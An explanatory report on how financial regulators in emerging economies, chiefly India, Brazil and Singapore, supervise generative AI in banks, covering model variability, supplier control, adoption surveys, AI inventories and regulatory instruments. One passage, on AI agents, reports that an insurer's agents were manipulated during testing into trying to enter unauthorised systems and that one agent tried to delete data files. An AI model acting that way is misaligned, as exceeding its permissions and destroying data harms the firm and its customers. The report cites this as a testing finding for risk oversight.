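# How financial regulators in emerging economies oversee generative AI

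## What generative AI does in a bank, and what a financial regulator can require

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or speech in response to a request. Banks use it to answer customers, summarise documents, write code and draft credit files, and insurers and brokers use it in similar ways. In most countries these firms need a licence from a financial regulator, which checks that they stay solvent and treat customers fairly. Regulators in India, Brazil, Singapore and elsewhere are working out how to oversee a technology that a bank usually rents from abroad and that neither the bank nor the regulator can fully inspect.

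A mid-sized bank might rent a model through a cloud service and use it in two tools. One is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees, cards and loans. The other reads a small company's accounts and drafts the loan assessment, which a credit officer corrects and signs.

The imaginary bank's drafting tool has a real counterpart. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, collected cases from the industry for a consultation report in June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In one case, a medium-sized regional bank used a tool that cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. In *The FSB's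 Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon infer from the accuracy figure that roughly one extraction in five still needed correcting. Because accuracy was over 80%, one in five is the upper limit, but even one in ten would put a lot of wrong figures into a credit file if nobody checked.

### How a model produces text

Both tools run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one developer trains and many other companies build products on. A foundation model that handles text is called a large language model, or LLM. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developer trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well which token comes next in a huge collection of writing. To answer a request, the model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one using these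 probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model picks the next word at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Suppose the draft so far reads "The applicant's income is", and the model gives "stable" a probability of 60%, "irregular" 30% and "unknown" 10%. At a temperature of 1, it uses those probabilities. At 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, it always picks "stable", so the same request should always get the same answer.

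Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to identical requests. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on financial tasks such as answering questions from US banks' annual filings, with 16 runs for each condition. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters returned identical text every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters was consistent in only 12.5% of runs (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). They cite work by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes the variation mainly to servers processing many customers' requests in batches, because the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. A tiny difference can change which of two closely ranked tokens the model picks, and the answers then differ from that token on.

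Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better. But they tested only five models, which is weak evidence for a rule about size, and both work at IBM, which makes one of the two models that scored perfectly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports a separate test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave distinct outputs in about 9% of exact repeats at temperature zero, compared with about 24% for GPT-4o mini. A small model probably helps, but a bank would still have to test the one it uses.

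A model's text can vary between runs without getting worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, yet in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) its success rate on a software-testing task stayed close to 96% in each of three runs. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model, given the same reasoning prompt twice, reached the same correct answer with two different derivations. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that the loan tool might repeat its recommendation while the written reasons, which the bank keeps on file, change from one run to the next.

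Generative models also invent facts, which the field calls hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to the way developers train and grade models. Some false statements are statistically similar to true ones, so a model trained to imitate text will produce both. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore only help, so developers who tune their models to score well end up with models that guess. A customer who asks the chatbot about a fee missing from its documents may get a precise but invented amount.

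### Who controls each layer

When a customer asks about the charge for repaying a loan early, the question passes through several companies. A software vendor's program searches the bank's fee schedule, adds the relevant passage and some standing instructions to the question, and sends it all to a cloud company, whose machines run the developer's model. The reply passes through the vendor's filters before it reaches the customer's phone.

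| Layer | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and parameters; when to change or retire the model |
| Cloud company | The machines that run the model; which versions are on offer; where the data goes |
| Software vendor | The chatbot and drafting tool; standing instructions, document search and filters |
| Bank | What the tools are for; the documents and customer data; who checks the output |

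A wrong answer could start at any layer. The bank may have left an old fee schedule in the system, the vendor's search may have retrieved the wrong paragraph, the cloud company may have switched model versions, or the model may have generated an incorrect fee. The bank can check its own documents easily enough, but for the other layers it mostly depends on what its suppliers choose to tell it.

Suppliers can also change an AI system without the bank doing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine developers that sell direct access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a version that a customer can pin, meaning keep using unchanged. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions. Even when a customer pins a model, the supplier can change the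 filters or standing instructions around it. None of the nine published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model now in service is the one the developer evaluated. The study covers only public documents, so a large bank may get more through a private contract, though a mid-sized bank has less bargaining power.

Even a pinned version expires, since developers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). The replacement can be better on average and still do worse on particular requests, according to earlier research cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Retiring a model can also cause errors that are hard to spot. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found cases in which the software caught the error from a missing model and displayed the error message as if the model had written it. A customer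 using the chatbot might mistake that message for the bank's answer.

So far both tools only write. An AI agent is a system built on a foundation model that also takes actions, such as making a payment. If the bank let its chatbot waive a fee or move money between accounts, the chatbot would become an agent, and its mistakes would affect customers' balances. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises the FSB's final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

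### What a financial regulator can reach

A central bank issues the currency and sets interest rates, and in many countries it also oversees banks. A securities regulator oversees brokers, fund managers and stock exchanges. India has one of each, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and the Securities and Exchange Board of India, plus a separate authority for insurance. In Singapore, a single body does all of this, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS).

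These authorities both write rules and supervise firms. A rule applies to every firm of a given type, and a firm that breaks it faces a penalty. In supervision, examiners read a particular firm's files, question its managers, test its controls and tell it what to fix. A rule might require the mid-sized bank to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, while a supervisor would ask for the chatbot's wrong answers from last month and the name of the person who reviewed them.

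Much of what regulators have published on AI consists of supervisory guidelines, which state what the regulator expects. Guidelines are not themselves law, but examiners use them when they judge a firm. MAS issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI, and their two sets of requirements take effect in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. The FSB's twelve practices carry less weight because the FSB has no power over any bank and calls them voluntary.

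A regulator typically has strong powers over a bank it licenses. It can demand documents, send in inspectors, stop a product, require more capital, impose fines, remove directors and, in extreme cases, withdraw the licence. It usually has none of these powers over a model developer in California or Hangzhou, because the developer holds no financial licence and may have no staff or property in the country. The regulator therefore has to work through the bank. It can tell the bank to use only suppliers that give notice of changes, or to stop using a model it cannot check. The developer can still refuse the bank's terms, and the bank then has to choose between using the model and keeping the regulator's approval.

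Freas and colleagues describe two gaps that recur when banks buy AI from outside suppliers. The bank lacks information about the supplier's training data and model, and it remains legally accountable for the results of a tool it did not build.

### Model risk management and what it assumes

Banks relied on quantitative models long before generative AI, and they have an established practice for validating, approving and monitoring them, called model risk management. US regulators set out an influential version in 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, replaced it in April. The bulletin defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates.

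A credit scorecard, for example, takes an applicant's income, debts and missed payments and returns a probability of default. Before the bank uses it, someone who did not build it checks that the theory makes sense and that the data resemble the bank's own customers. Afterwards the bank compares predictions with results, checking whether about 5% of the borrowers given a 5% chance of default did default. If 9% did, the bank recalibrates or replaces the scorecard.

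This routine relies on a fixed model, a defined output that the bank can test, and access to information about how the model was built. All three conditions are harder to meet with the loan-drafting tool.

A scorecard changes only when the bank changes it, but the vendor of a rented model may update it at any time. A validation that the bank finished in March may therefore not describe the model running in June. The bank can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, where nobody outside can update it, though it then has to pay for the hardware and for people who can run it.

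Testing is harder because the output is prose. A bank can check a predicted default against what happened, but two pages on a furniture maker's prospects have no single correct version, and a second run may word them differently. The bank can still test parts of the draft. Khatchadourian and Franco measured wording separately from facts. For the facts, they compared each answer's cited sources and numbers, allowing the numbers to differ by up to 5%. The regional bank in the FSB report measured how accurately its tool extracted data, and found that the tool matched human reviewers at spotting inconsistencies and signs of fraud in every test case. Neither method shows whether the draft's argument is sound, so the credit officer must judge that.

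The assumption that validators have access to information about the model fails most completely. To judge whether a model suits its purpose, a validator wants to know what data went into it and why the developer built it as it did, but a bank renting a commercial model rarely learns either. The bank may not be free to test the model, either. Six of the nine developers in the study by Abraham and Bucknall have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid some competitive uses, which may discourage outside testing. Methods exist for explaining a model's output from the outside, but they also have limits.

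Some of this predates generative AI. Banks have long bought credit scores from companies that keep the formula secret, and the US guidance includes advice on vendors' products. But a bank can still compare those scores with defaults, a check it loses with a rented language model.

The US agencies responded by excluding generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask the industry for information instead. The OCC adds that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. Regulators elsewhere who want a US text to adapt will find nothing in the guidance about chatbots or drafting tools.

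### What differs in an emerging economy

"Emerging economy" has no fixed legal meaning. It usually refers to a low- or middle-income country whose markets and institutions are developing quickly and are already closely connected to the rest of the world. India and Brazil are standard examples, and a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee used the term for India in its August 2025 report on AI in finance.

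Singapore is a rich country, but it matters to the other countries because MAS has issued a detailed framework and led the international work. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, heads the FSB's group on AI (FSB, 2026). The FSB's members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and its regional groups reach about 70 more, so ideas from Singapore can reach regulators with far smaller budgets.

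A regulator's budget limits how much it can examine for itself. A central bank that pays public-sector salaries competes for machine-learning specialists with the banks it supervises and with technology companies abroad. If it has only a handful of these specialists, it cannot study every bank's chatbot in detail and has to rely more on what banks report about themselves.

Most of the models come from other countries. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five are American, and the others are French, Chinese, Canadian and Israeli. The RBI committee recommended building Indian models for the financial sector, but by its figures, public AI investment in 2024 was $1.25 billion in India and $47.5 billion in China.

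Each additional language requires more testing, because a chatbot's answers in English and Hindi reveal little about how it will answer in Odia or Santali. A regulator's examiners may not read those languages. Yet the customers who speak them could benefit most from the technology. The RBI committee expects multilingual AI to bring financial services to millions of people who lack them. Someone opening a first account may have no credit history for a lender to consult, and is also less likely to notice when a chatbot invents a fee. The committee favored access, at least for low-risk uses of AI, where it recommended a more tolerant approach to compliance.

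## Finding out which models institutions use

Before a regulator can question banks about their AI systems, it has to find out which ones they use. It has two main tools, surveys and AI inventories. A regulator can survey hundreds of institutions at once to learn roughly how common AI is and which kinds of firm use it. An AI inventory is a register that each institution keeps of its own AI systems, listing each one's purpose, owner, supplier and level of risk. Examiners visiting a bank can use its inventory to see which systems to ask about.

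A regulator with enough specialists can also examine a few banks closely. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how a selection of banks managed the risks of their AI models, and that December it published the practices it observed, including AI inventories. The review gave detail about those banks but did not estimate how many institutions nationwide used AI. Surveys run in India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya between late 2024 and mid-2025 put the share of institutions using AI at about 11% to 50%.

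### How many institutions use AI

The RBI ran two surveys, which its committee used in the August 2025 report. The report's recommendations have no legal force. Between February and May 2025, the supervision department sent a short questionnaire to 612 institutions, including banks, non-bank lenders and firms that buy bad loans, which together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI. The fintech department surveyed 76 selected banks, lenders and technology firms in more depth and interviewed the technology or digital chiefs of 55 of them.

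Most of the institutions that reported not using AI were small. None of the smallest class of urban co-operative banks used it, and fewer than 10% of the larger ones did. Of the 171 non-bank lenders, 27% used AI. Large public and private banks used it more, though mostly in simple rule-based systems or early trials of more advanced ones. The RBI attributes the gap to limited capacity, a weak business case and the cost of infrastructure.

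Brazil has the same divide. In February and March 2025, the country's central bank, the Banco Central do Brasil, surveyed 606 institutions that together held 96% of the financial system's assets. It found that 162 of them (26.7%) used AI. All 13 banks in the two largest size classes used it, compared with 57% and 26% in the next two classes and 5% of credit unions.

The Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Estabilidade Financeira* (2025), its November financial stability report, concludes that AI use reflects an institution's technological maturity and capacity to invest. This is plausible, but the published figures support it only indirectly, because they group institutions by type and size and do not measure maturity separately. The most direct evidence is that 55.6% of AI users cited implementation costs as a challenge and 67.9% cited the need for specialised training. Large banks have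 ample funds to invest, and Febraban (2026), the banks' association, expects the sector's technology budget to reach R$50.4 billion in 2026. Payment companies fit the pattern less well, because the central bank describes their adoption as low, yet 38% of them used AI, well above the average.

The Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Prudential Authority, which share financial supervision in South Africa, received about 2,100 responses to a joint survey between October and December 2024. Only 220 respondents, or 10.6%, used AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (Hlophe and Mabetha, 2025). In the Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector*, 50% of the 125 institutions covered had adopted AI. More than half of the 125 were digital lenders.

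| Country | Period | Institutions | Share using AI | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | February to May 2025 | 612 | 20.8% | At least one system live or in development |
| Brazil | February to March 2025 | 606 | 26.7% | IT products or services that employ AI models, pilots included |
| South Africa | October to December 2024 | About 2,100 | 10.6% | Use reported by the firm, in a voluntary survey |
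| Kenya | Position at end of 2024 | 125 | 50% | The institution said it had adopted AI |

### Why the percentages don't compare

On these figures, AI is nearly five times as common in Kenyan finance as in South African finance. Much of that gap comes from who answered. Investment firms and the insurance sector supplied over 1,800 of the South African responses. South Africa has only 158 registered insurers, so most of the 744 responses in the insurance category must have come from brokers. Few small brokerages have much reason to buy an AI system. Among banks alone, the shares were much closer, at 45% in Brazil, 52% in South Africa and 66% in Kenya.

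The South African bank figure is uncertain because only 21 of the country's 67 banks answered. Of those, 11 used AI, so the true share could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 46 banks used it, to 85%, if all of them did. Hlophe and Mabetha warn that the two-month response window may have kept out larger institutions, which often need internal approval before they can respond.

The surveys also set different thresholds for use. India's 20.8% includes institutions that were still developing their first system. Brazil's 26.7% includes pilots, and only 58.6% of those users, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, had a model in production. In Kenya, half of the institutions said they had adopted AI, but only 24% placed themselves at the third level or higher on a five-level scale of AI maturity, where AI is at work in at least one business process. With similar thresholds, Kenya's lead over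 Brazil drops from 23 percentage points to about 8.

Definitions of AI also differ. The RBI counted rule-based systems that do not learn from data, and the South African survey also included rule-based systems. A program that flags every transfer above a fixed amount might therefore count as AI in India. The Kenyan report describes AI as relying on machine learning and large data sets, so a bank in Nairobi could reasonably leave the same program out. Hlophe and Mabetha acknowledge that firms may have understood the terms quite differently.

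Finally, a percentage of institutions gives a small credit union the same weight as a bank with tens of millions of customers. About a quarter of Brazilian institutions use AI, including all 13 of the country's largest banks, which make up 2% of the institutions in the survey but hold most of the country's banking assets. The share of assets held by institutions that use AI is therefore a better guide for questions about customers or financial stability. Counting institutions is more useful to a regulator that wants to know how many small lenders will need help with AI.

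A much higher figure for Brazil appeared in October 2026. Anbima, a capital markets trade association, found that 92% of the firms it surveyed used AI, according to Startupi's *Inteligência artificial no mercado de capitais* (2026). Anbima surveyed a different part of the financial sector, and its results came out a year and a half after the central bank's survey, so the two figures don't show that AI use more than tripled in that time. Firms may also answer a trade association more freely than an authority that can inspect them.

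Use probably rose a good deal in that time. About 41% of the Brazilian institutions that used AI in early 2025 had started within the previous 12 months, so figures of this kind go out of date quickly. The central bank has since run another survey, but in September 2026, when the earlier figures were 18 months old, it was still analysing the answers, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC monitora uso de IA por instituições financeiras e mapeia riscos* (2026). Only a repeated survey can measure the change. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority (2025) announced that their report revealed "a steady increase in AI usage", but this was their first survey, so it can't show a trend.

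### What the systems are, and who checks them

Generative AI is already common among institutions that use AI. In Brazil 62.3% of these institutions used it, compared with 58% for statistical methods, and in Kenya 68% did. That is about one in six of all institutions surveyed in Brazil and one in three in Kenya. In the RBI's survey of 76 firms, 67% were exploring at least one use of generative AI. The interviews showed that most of these uses were experiments, such as internal chatbots for employees, and that firms were reluctant to use them to offer financial services to customers. An Indian bank with a drafting tool like the one in the running example would have been ahead of most of its peers.

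The most common uses are routine ones, such as customer support and credit assessment. Of the 583 AI applications in the Indian survey, 15.6% were in customer support and 13.7% in credit underwriting. Slightly over half of the Brazilian users had customer-service chatbots, and about as many used AI to analyse documents. In Kenya, 65% of respondents listed credit risk assessment. The Kenyan and Indian figures for credit aren't directly comparable, because the Kenyan one is a share of institutions and the Indian one is a share of applications, so a bank with ten applications counts ten times in the Indian survey.

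Among Brazilian users, 71.6% had AI models from outside suppliers and 63% had models developed by their own technology department. In Kenya, 46% of institutions developed AI applications themselves and 40% outsourced the work. An application that a bank builds itself can still run on a rented foundation model, so these figures don't show who controls the underlying model. Neither the RBI nor the Banco Central do Brasil named foundation models in its published results. A regulator that learned of a serious fault in one model could not use those results to find the banks that depend on it.

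The Indian figures on controls are low. Of the 127 institutions that used or were developing AI:

| Control | Share of the 127 |
|---|---|
| Periodic retraining of models | 37% |
| Checks for bias and fairness | 35% |
| A person involved in the process | 28% |
| Monitoring for drift, meaning changes in the data or the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Audit logs, which record what a system did | 18% |
| Explanation tools | 15% |
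| Regular audits | 14% |
| Performance monitoring in real time | 14% |

Some of these gaps are less serious than they seem. A bank with a simple rule-based system can read the rules, so it doesn't need the explanation tools SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's result. Institutions still building their first system have nothing live to log or monitor. These reasons don't excuse every gap, though. An audit log is useful for almost any live system, and without one a bank can't reconstruct what its chatbot told a customer last month. The bias checks also stopped when development ended, so they would miss a problem that appeared once customers began using the system.

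Other countries reported higher figures in answer to looser questions. In Brazil, 67.3% of users continuously monitored performance, and 32.7% used explanation tools. In Kenya, 56% of adopters had some measure in place to make their models explainable, which could be anything from a technical method to a written policy. Hlophe and Mabetha write that 21% of South African institutions used no explanation method, but their chart shows 34% of AI users without one. The chart is more likely to be right, because the insurance and investment firms it shows without a method already make up about 30% of all users.

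The institutions reported all of these figures themselves. A firm that ticks "continuous monitoring" may have a team watching a dashboard, or an engineer who checks it only after a complaint. A supervisor has to pick a system and ask to see its records to find out which.

### What an inventory records

For that the supervisor needs a list of systems. The inventory entry for the imaginary bank's loan-drafting tool might look like this:

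| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reads a small company's accounts and drafts a loan assessment |
| Type | Generative AI; writes text and takes no actions |
| Owner | Head of small-business lending |
| Users and people affected | 40 credit officers; about 300 applicants a month |
| Suppliers | Names of the software vendor, cloud company and model developer |
| Model version | Exact dated version, pinned in September 2026; developer retires it in August 2027 |
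| Data | Applicants' accounts and repayment history; the cloud company processes them abroad |
| Human check | A credit officer corrects and signs every draft |
| Last test | September 2026; the tool extracted 94 of 100 sampled figures correctly |
| Known problems | Misreads some scanned tables |
| Risk rating | High, because the drafts influence who gets a loan |
| Next review | March 2027, or at any change of model |

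Each inventory entry describes one use of a model, so a bank's chatbot and its credit-file tool need separate entries even if they run on the same model. A wrong figure in a credit file and a wrong fee in a chat do different kinds of harm and need different checks. Both entries should identify the model in exactly the same way, so that when the developer announces it will retire that version, the bank can search the inventory for everything it has to retest. A regulator that collects inventories from many banks can run the same search to see which suppliers they share.

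The version field is easy to fill in badly, because a model can change while its name stays the same. An inventory that listed only "deepseek-chat", for example, would have looked correct through every change DeepSeek made to the model. The bank needs to record a dated version if the supplier offers one. If the supplier doesn't, the bank should note that in the entry, as a warning that the last test may be out of date.

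The owner should be a person in the business who can switch the tool off. If the bank lists its IT department as the owner of every tool, an examiner who asks why the drafts have become more optimistic about restaurants may find that nobody feels responsible for answering. The bank should keep the 100 sampled figures as well as the score, so that someone can repeat the test.

An inventory also needs a rule about what to record. A bank that registers every spam filter in full will spend a lot of time on paperwork, and its staff will learn to avoid calling tools AI. One sensible compromise is a two-line entry for uses that could do little harm and a full entry for anything that affects a customer's money, credit or data. Both kinds go out of date unless the bank updates them when something changes, because an annual update could miss most of the time a model version is in use.

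### What inventories miss

Even a careful inventory covers only the systems that people report. Suppose a credit officer finds the bank's official drafting tool clumsy, so she pastes a furniture maker's accounts into a free public chatbot on her own phone, asks for a clearer summary and copies the result into the credit file. Because the bank didn't buy the chatbot, no one reviewed it or added it to the inventory. A company that has no contract with the bank now holds the customer's accounts, and the credit file contains machine-written text that looks like the officer's own work.

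A bank can search its network records for visits to chatbot websites, but these won't show what staff do on their personal phones. A ban is also hard to enforce on those phones, and it gives staff a reason to hide their chatbot use. Providing an approved tool that is good enough to use, along with a clear rule about customer data, probably works better. Many institutions don't have such a rule yet. Only 24.1% of the Brazilian institutions using AI had a formal policy and procedures for it, and 59% of Kenyan adopters had no AI policy. Most institutions the RBI surveyed did not mention training employees about AI risks.

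AI also reaches banks through software they already own. A supplier can add a feature that summarises emails or scores sales leads in a routine update, years after the bank approved the original product. South African firms listed Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, among their generative AI tools, and the risks they rated in the South African survey included "embedded or 'hidden' models". In India, outside suppliers provided most of the cybersecurity applications. The RBI's total of 583 applications across 127 institutions averages fewer than five each. A large bank would probably exceed five by counting only the AI features in its office, security and customer-service software.

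The Banco Central do Brasil's survey asked whether institutions used IT products and services that employ AI models, which is broad enough to cover an AI feature inside a security program. But an institution can only say yes if it knows the feature is there. About a quarter of the 606 institutions reported no procedures for managing relationships with outside suppliers, so some of the 444 that answered "no" may use such products without knowing it.

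AI used by contractors is even harder to find out about. If a bank hires a call centre that then starts using a chatbot, the bank's customers are dealing with AI that the bank neither bought nor installed. The RBI report notes that outsourcing agreements do not explicitly cover how a contractor governs its AI. The bank may therefore have no clear right to be told about the chatbot unless it writes one into the contract.

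An examiner can check how complete a model inventory is by comparing it with software invoices, update notices, network logs and contracts for outsourced services, all of which help identify systems that should have an entry. The examiner can also ask a few credit officers to show how they wrote their last assessment.

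## Choosing between advice, guidelines, binding rules and existing law

In early 2025, few of the Indian institutions using AI kept audit logs. A regulator that wants every bank to keep them can publish advice, issue a supervisory guideline or write a binding rule. It can also argue that existing law on outsourcing, personal data or consumer protection already requires them.

Singapore has chosen guidelines. India's main document on AI in banking is a committee's advice to the central bank. Brazil has relied on general rules, and its Senate has passed a bill that covers AI in every sector.

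| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Scope | Generative AI | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency principles | November 2018 | Voluntary | Financial firms | Not named; they predate today's chatbots | On publication |
| Singapore: MindForge toolkit | 20 March 2026 | Industry guidance | Financial firms | Covered, along with AI agents | None |
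| Singapore: MAS guidelines | 7 October 2026 | Supervisory guidelines | All financial institutions | Covered, along with AI agents | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| India: RBI committee report | 13 August 2025 | Advice to the RBI | Banks, other lenders, payment and fintech firms | Covered, along with other AI | None |
| Brazil: general data protection law | August 2018 | Law, with fines | Anyone who processes personal data | Not named; applies if personal data is involved | September 2020; fines from August 2021 |
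| Brazil: bill PL 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate, December 2024 | None until enacted | All sectors | Has its own provisions | Depends on enactment |
| International: FSB sound practices | Draft June 2026, final October 2026 | Voluntary | Financial institutions | Covered, but not written for the risks of the most advanced models | None |

### What happens to a bank that ignores a guideline

According to its website, MAS's notices are legally binding, while breaching a guideline is not an offence and brings no civil penalty. However, how well a firm follows guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk.

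That assessment can cost a bank a lot of money. In 2023 DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had a series of outages in its digital services. MAS raised the bank's capital requirement by multiplying its risk-weighted assets for operational risk, which represent possible losses from failed systems and mistakes, by 1.8. A bank with S$10 billion of these assets would have to count them as S$18 billion. At a 10% capital requirement, it would need another S$0.8 billion in capital. In November 2023 MAS also stopped DBS from making non-essential IT changes for six months.

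The DBS case shows why a bank's managers take a supervisor's opinion seriously even where no fine is possible. It doesn't prove that MAS would go as far over an AI guideline alone, because the case was about outages and binding technology rules also applied to the bank.

India offers a similar case under binding rules. In April 2024 the RBI ordered Kotak Mahindra Bank to stop taking on new customers online and issuing new credit cards. Examiners had found serious deficiencies over two years, including in the bank's IT inventory and its management of suppliers. The RBI acted under section 35A of the Banking Regulation Act, which lets it give banks binding directions. It lifted the restrictions in February 2025. The RBI did not need an AI rule to act, and it could presumably treat an unrecorded chatbot as a gap in a bank's IT inventory.

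### Singapore's path from principles to guidelines

MAS began in 2018 with principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analytics. It set goals for firms and let them decide most of how to meet them. After its 2024 review of banks, MAS published recommendations on managing AI models. On 13 November 2025 it opened a consultation on draft guidelines intended to complement the 2018 principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

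The draft covered oversight by the board and senior managers, the systems and policies a firm needs to find its AI uses and rate their risks, controls over an AI system's life cycle from design to retirement, and whether the firm has enough skilled people and suitable technology. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists data management, human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management among the life-cycle controls. A firm would apply these controls according to their relevance and the harm each AI use could do.

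The draft also distinguished between firms by how deeply they used AI. Sanganeria explains that firms that had built it into their business processes were to adopt the full set of measures, while others needed only basic policies. A small broker whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot to tidy up an email would mainly need a rule on what they may paste into the chatbot.

While MAS was reviewing the responses, the industry wrote practical guidance to go with the draft. On 20 March 2026 MAS published a toolkit from Project MindForge, a group of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners. It contains case studies from the firms involved and a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice. Four days later the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance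 and Risk Management Published for Singapore*.

A bank unsure what "adequate testing" means can look up what another bank did, which is more helpful than a principle. But firms that MAS supervises helped write the toolkit's examples, and examples tend to become the standard. If the leading banks leave out a test because they find it too expensive, a smaller bank can cite the toolkit to justify leaving it out too. MAS can still ask for more, but an examiner would have to explain why following the industry's own toolkit was not enough.

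MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The clearest change is the timetable. Under the draft, firms would have had 12 months to meet everything. They now have until 7 October 2027 to meet sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to meet sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and capabilities.

The extra year probably reflects the amount of work. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but with detailed controls that would still require major compliance projects. The order also makes sense, because a bank can't test and monitor its AI systems properly until it knows which ones it has.

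But by the time section 5 applies, developers will probably have retired most of the model versions that were in use when MAS issued the guidelines. The imaginary bank could launch its chatbot in Singapore now and replace the model twice before MAS expected the new controls to be in place. Existing rules on technology risk and fair dealing would cover the chatbot in the meantime.

The announcement also gave more prominence to AI from outside suppliers. The draft included it among the life-cycle controls, whereas Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists it as one of four key expectations, alongside clear accountability, life-cycle risk management and proportionality. This may only be a change of emphasis. The guidelines also cover AI agents, but MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance agents need, according to Tan's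 *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026).

Singapore's guidelines also matter in neighbouring countries because they apply on a group basis, according to Digital Policy Alert. Singapore's three big banking groups own banks in countries such as Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and India. A subsidiary in Jakarta may therefore have to follow its parent's AI policy, written to satisfy MAS, before its own regulator asks for anything similar.

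### India's report as advice

The RBI set up its committee on 26 December 2024 and published the report on its website on 13 August 2025. The announcement, RBI's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), summarises the 26 recommendations but does not adopt any of them, so Indian banks were not required to follow them.

The committee starts from seven principles, which it calls sutras, after the short maxims of classical Indian texts:

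1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People first.
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity.
5. Accountability.
6. Understandable by design.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability.

The third principle is unusual for a document about risk. A bank and its examiner could both cite the list in a dispute over a chatbot, the bank for innovation and the examiner for safety, and the principles alone don't settle which should take priority.

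The 26 recommendations come under six pillars. Three of them (infrastructure, policy and capacity) are meant to encourage innovation, and the other three (governance, protection and assurance) to limit risk. Many of the measures in the first group, such as shared computing power and data, a sandbox and Indian AI models built for finance, are jobs for the state or the whole industry. Each bank would have more to do under the second group. Its board would approve an AI policy, and the bank would extend its product approvals, consumer protection, cybersecurity and audits to cover AI. It would also tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

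Only one of the committee's eight members was a serving RBI official. The others included two professors of computer science, a senior civil servant from the technology ministry, a lawyer, an executive from HDFC Bank and the head of security AI research at Microsoft India. The outside members brought technical knowledge that a central bank would struggle to hire. However, employees of a large bank and a large AI supplier also helped draft advice on how to regulate their employers, and no member came from a consumer organisation.

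A recommendation binds banks only if the RBI turns it into a direction. The report makes this easier by including an annex of AI-specific additions to the RBI's Master Directions, its binding rulebooks on subjects such as outsourcing and IT. Two other annexes contain an outline of a board policy and a sample form for reporting AI incidents. Instead of writing a separate AI rulebook, the RBI could, for example, add a clause on AI to the outsourcing rules and enforce it with the powers it used against Kotak Mahindra.

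Adding AI to existing rulebooks scatters the duties, so a compliance officer at a small co-operative bank would have to check several documents to learn what the bank owes its customers when it buys a chatbot. Singapore puts most of these duties in one place. India's securities regulator has also written its own AI rules for the firms it oversees, so a financial group with a bank and a broker has to follow both sets of rules.

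### Brazil and the reach of existing law

The Banco Central do Brasil has supervised AI through its general rules on risk management, data and outsourcing. One of the most important is Resolution 4,893, which the National Monetary Council issued in 2021 on cybersecurity and cloud services. A bank that hires a company for important data processing or cloud services must notify the central bank within ten days, and the contract must give the central bank access to the data and to information about the service. The resolution can apply to a rented AI model that processes loan files in a cloud company's data centre, even though its text does not mention AI.

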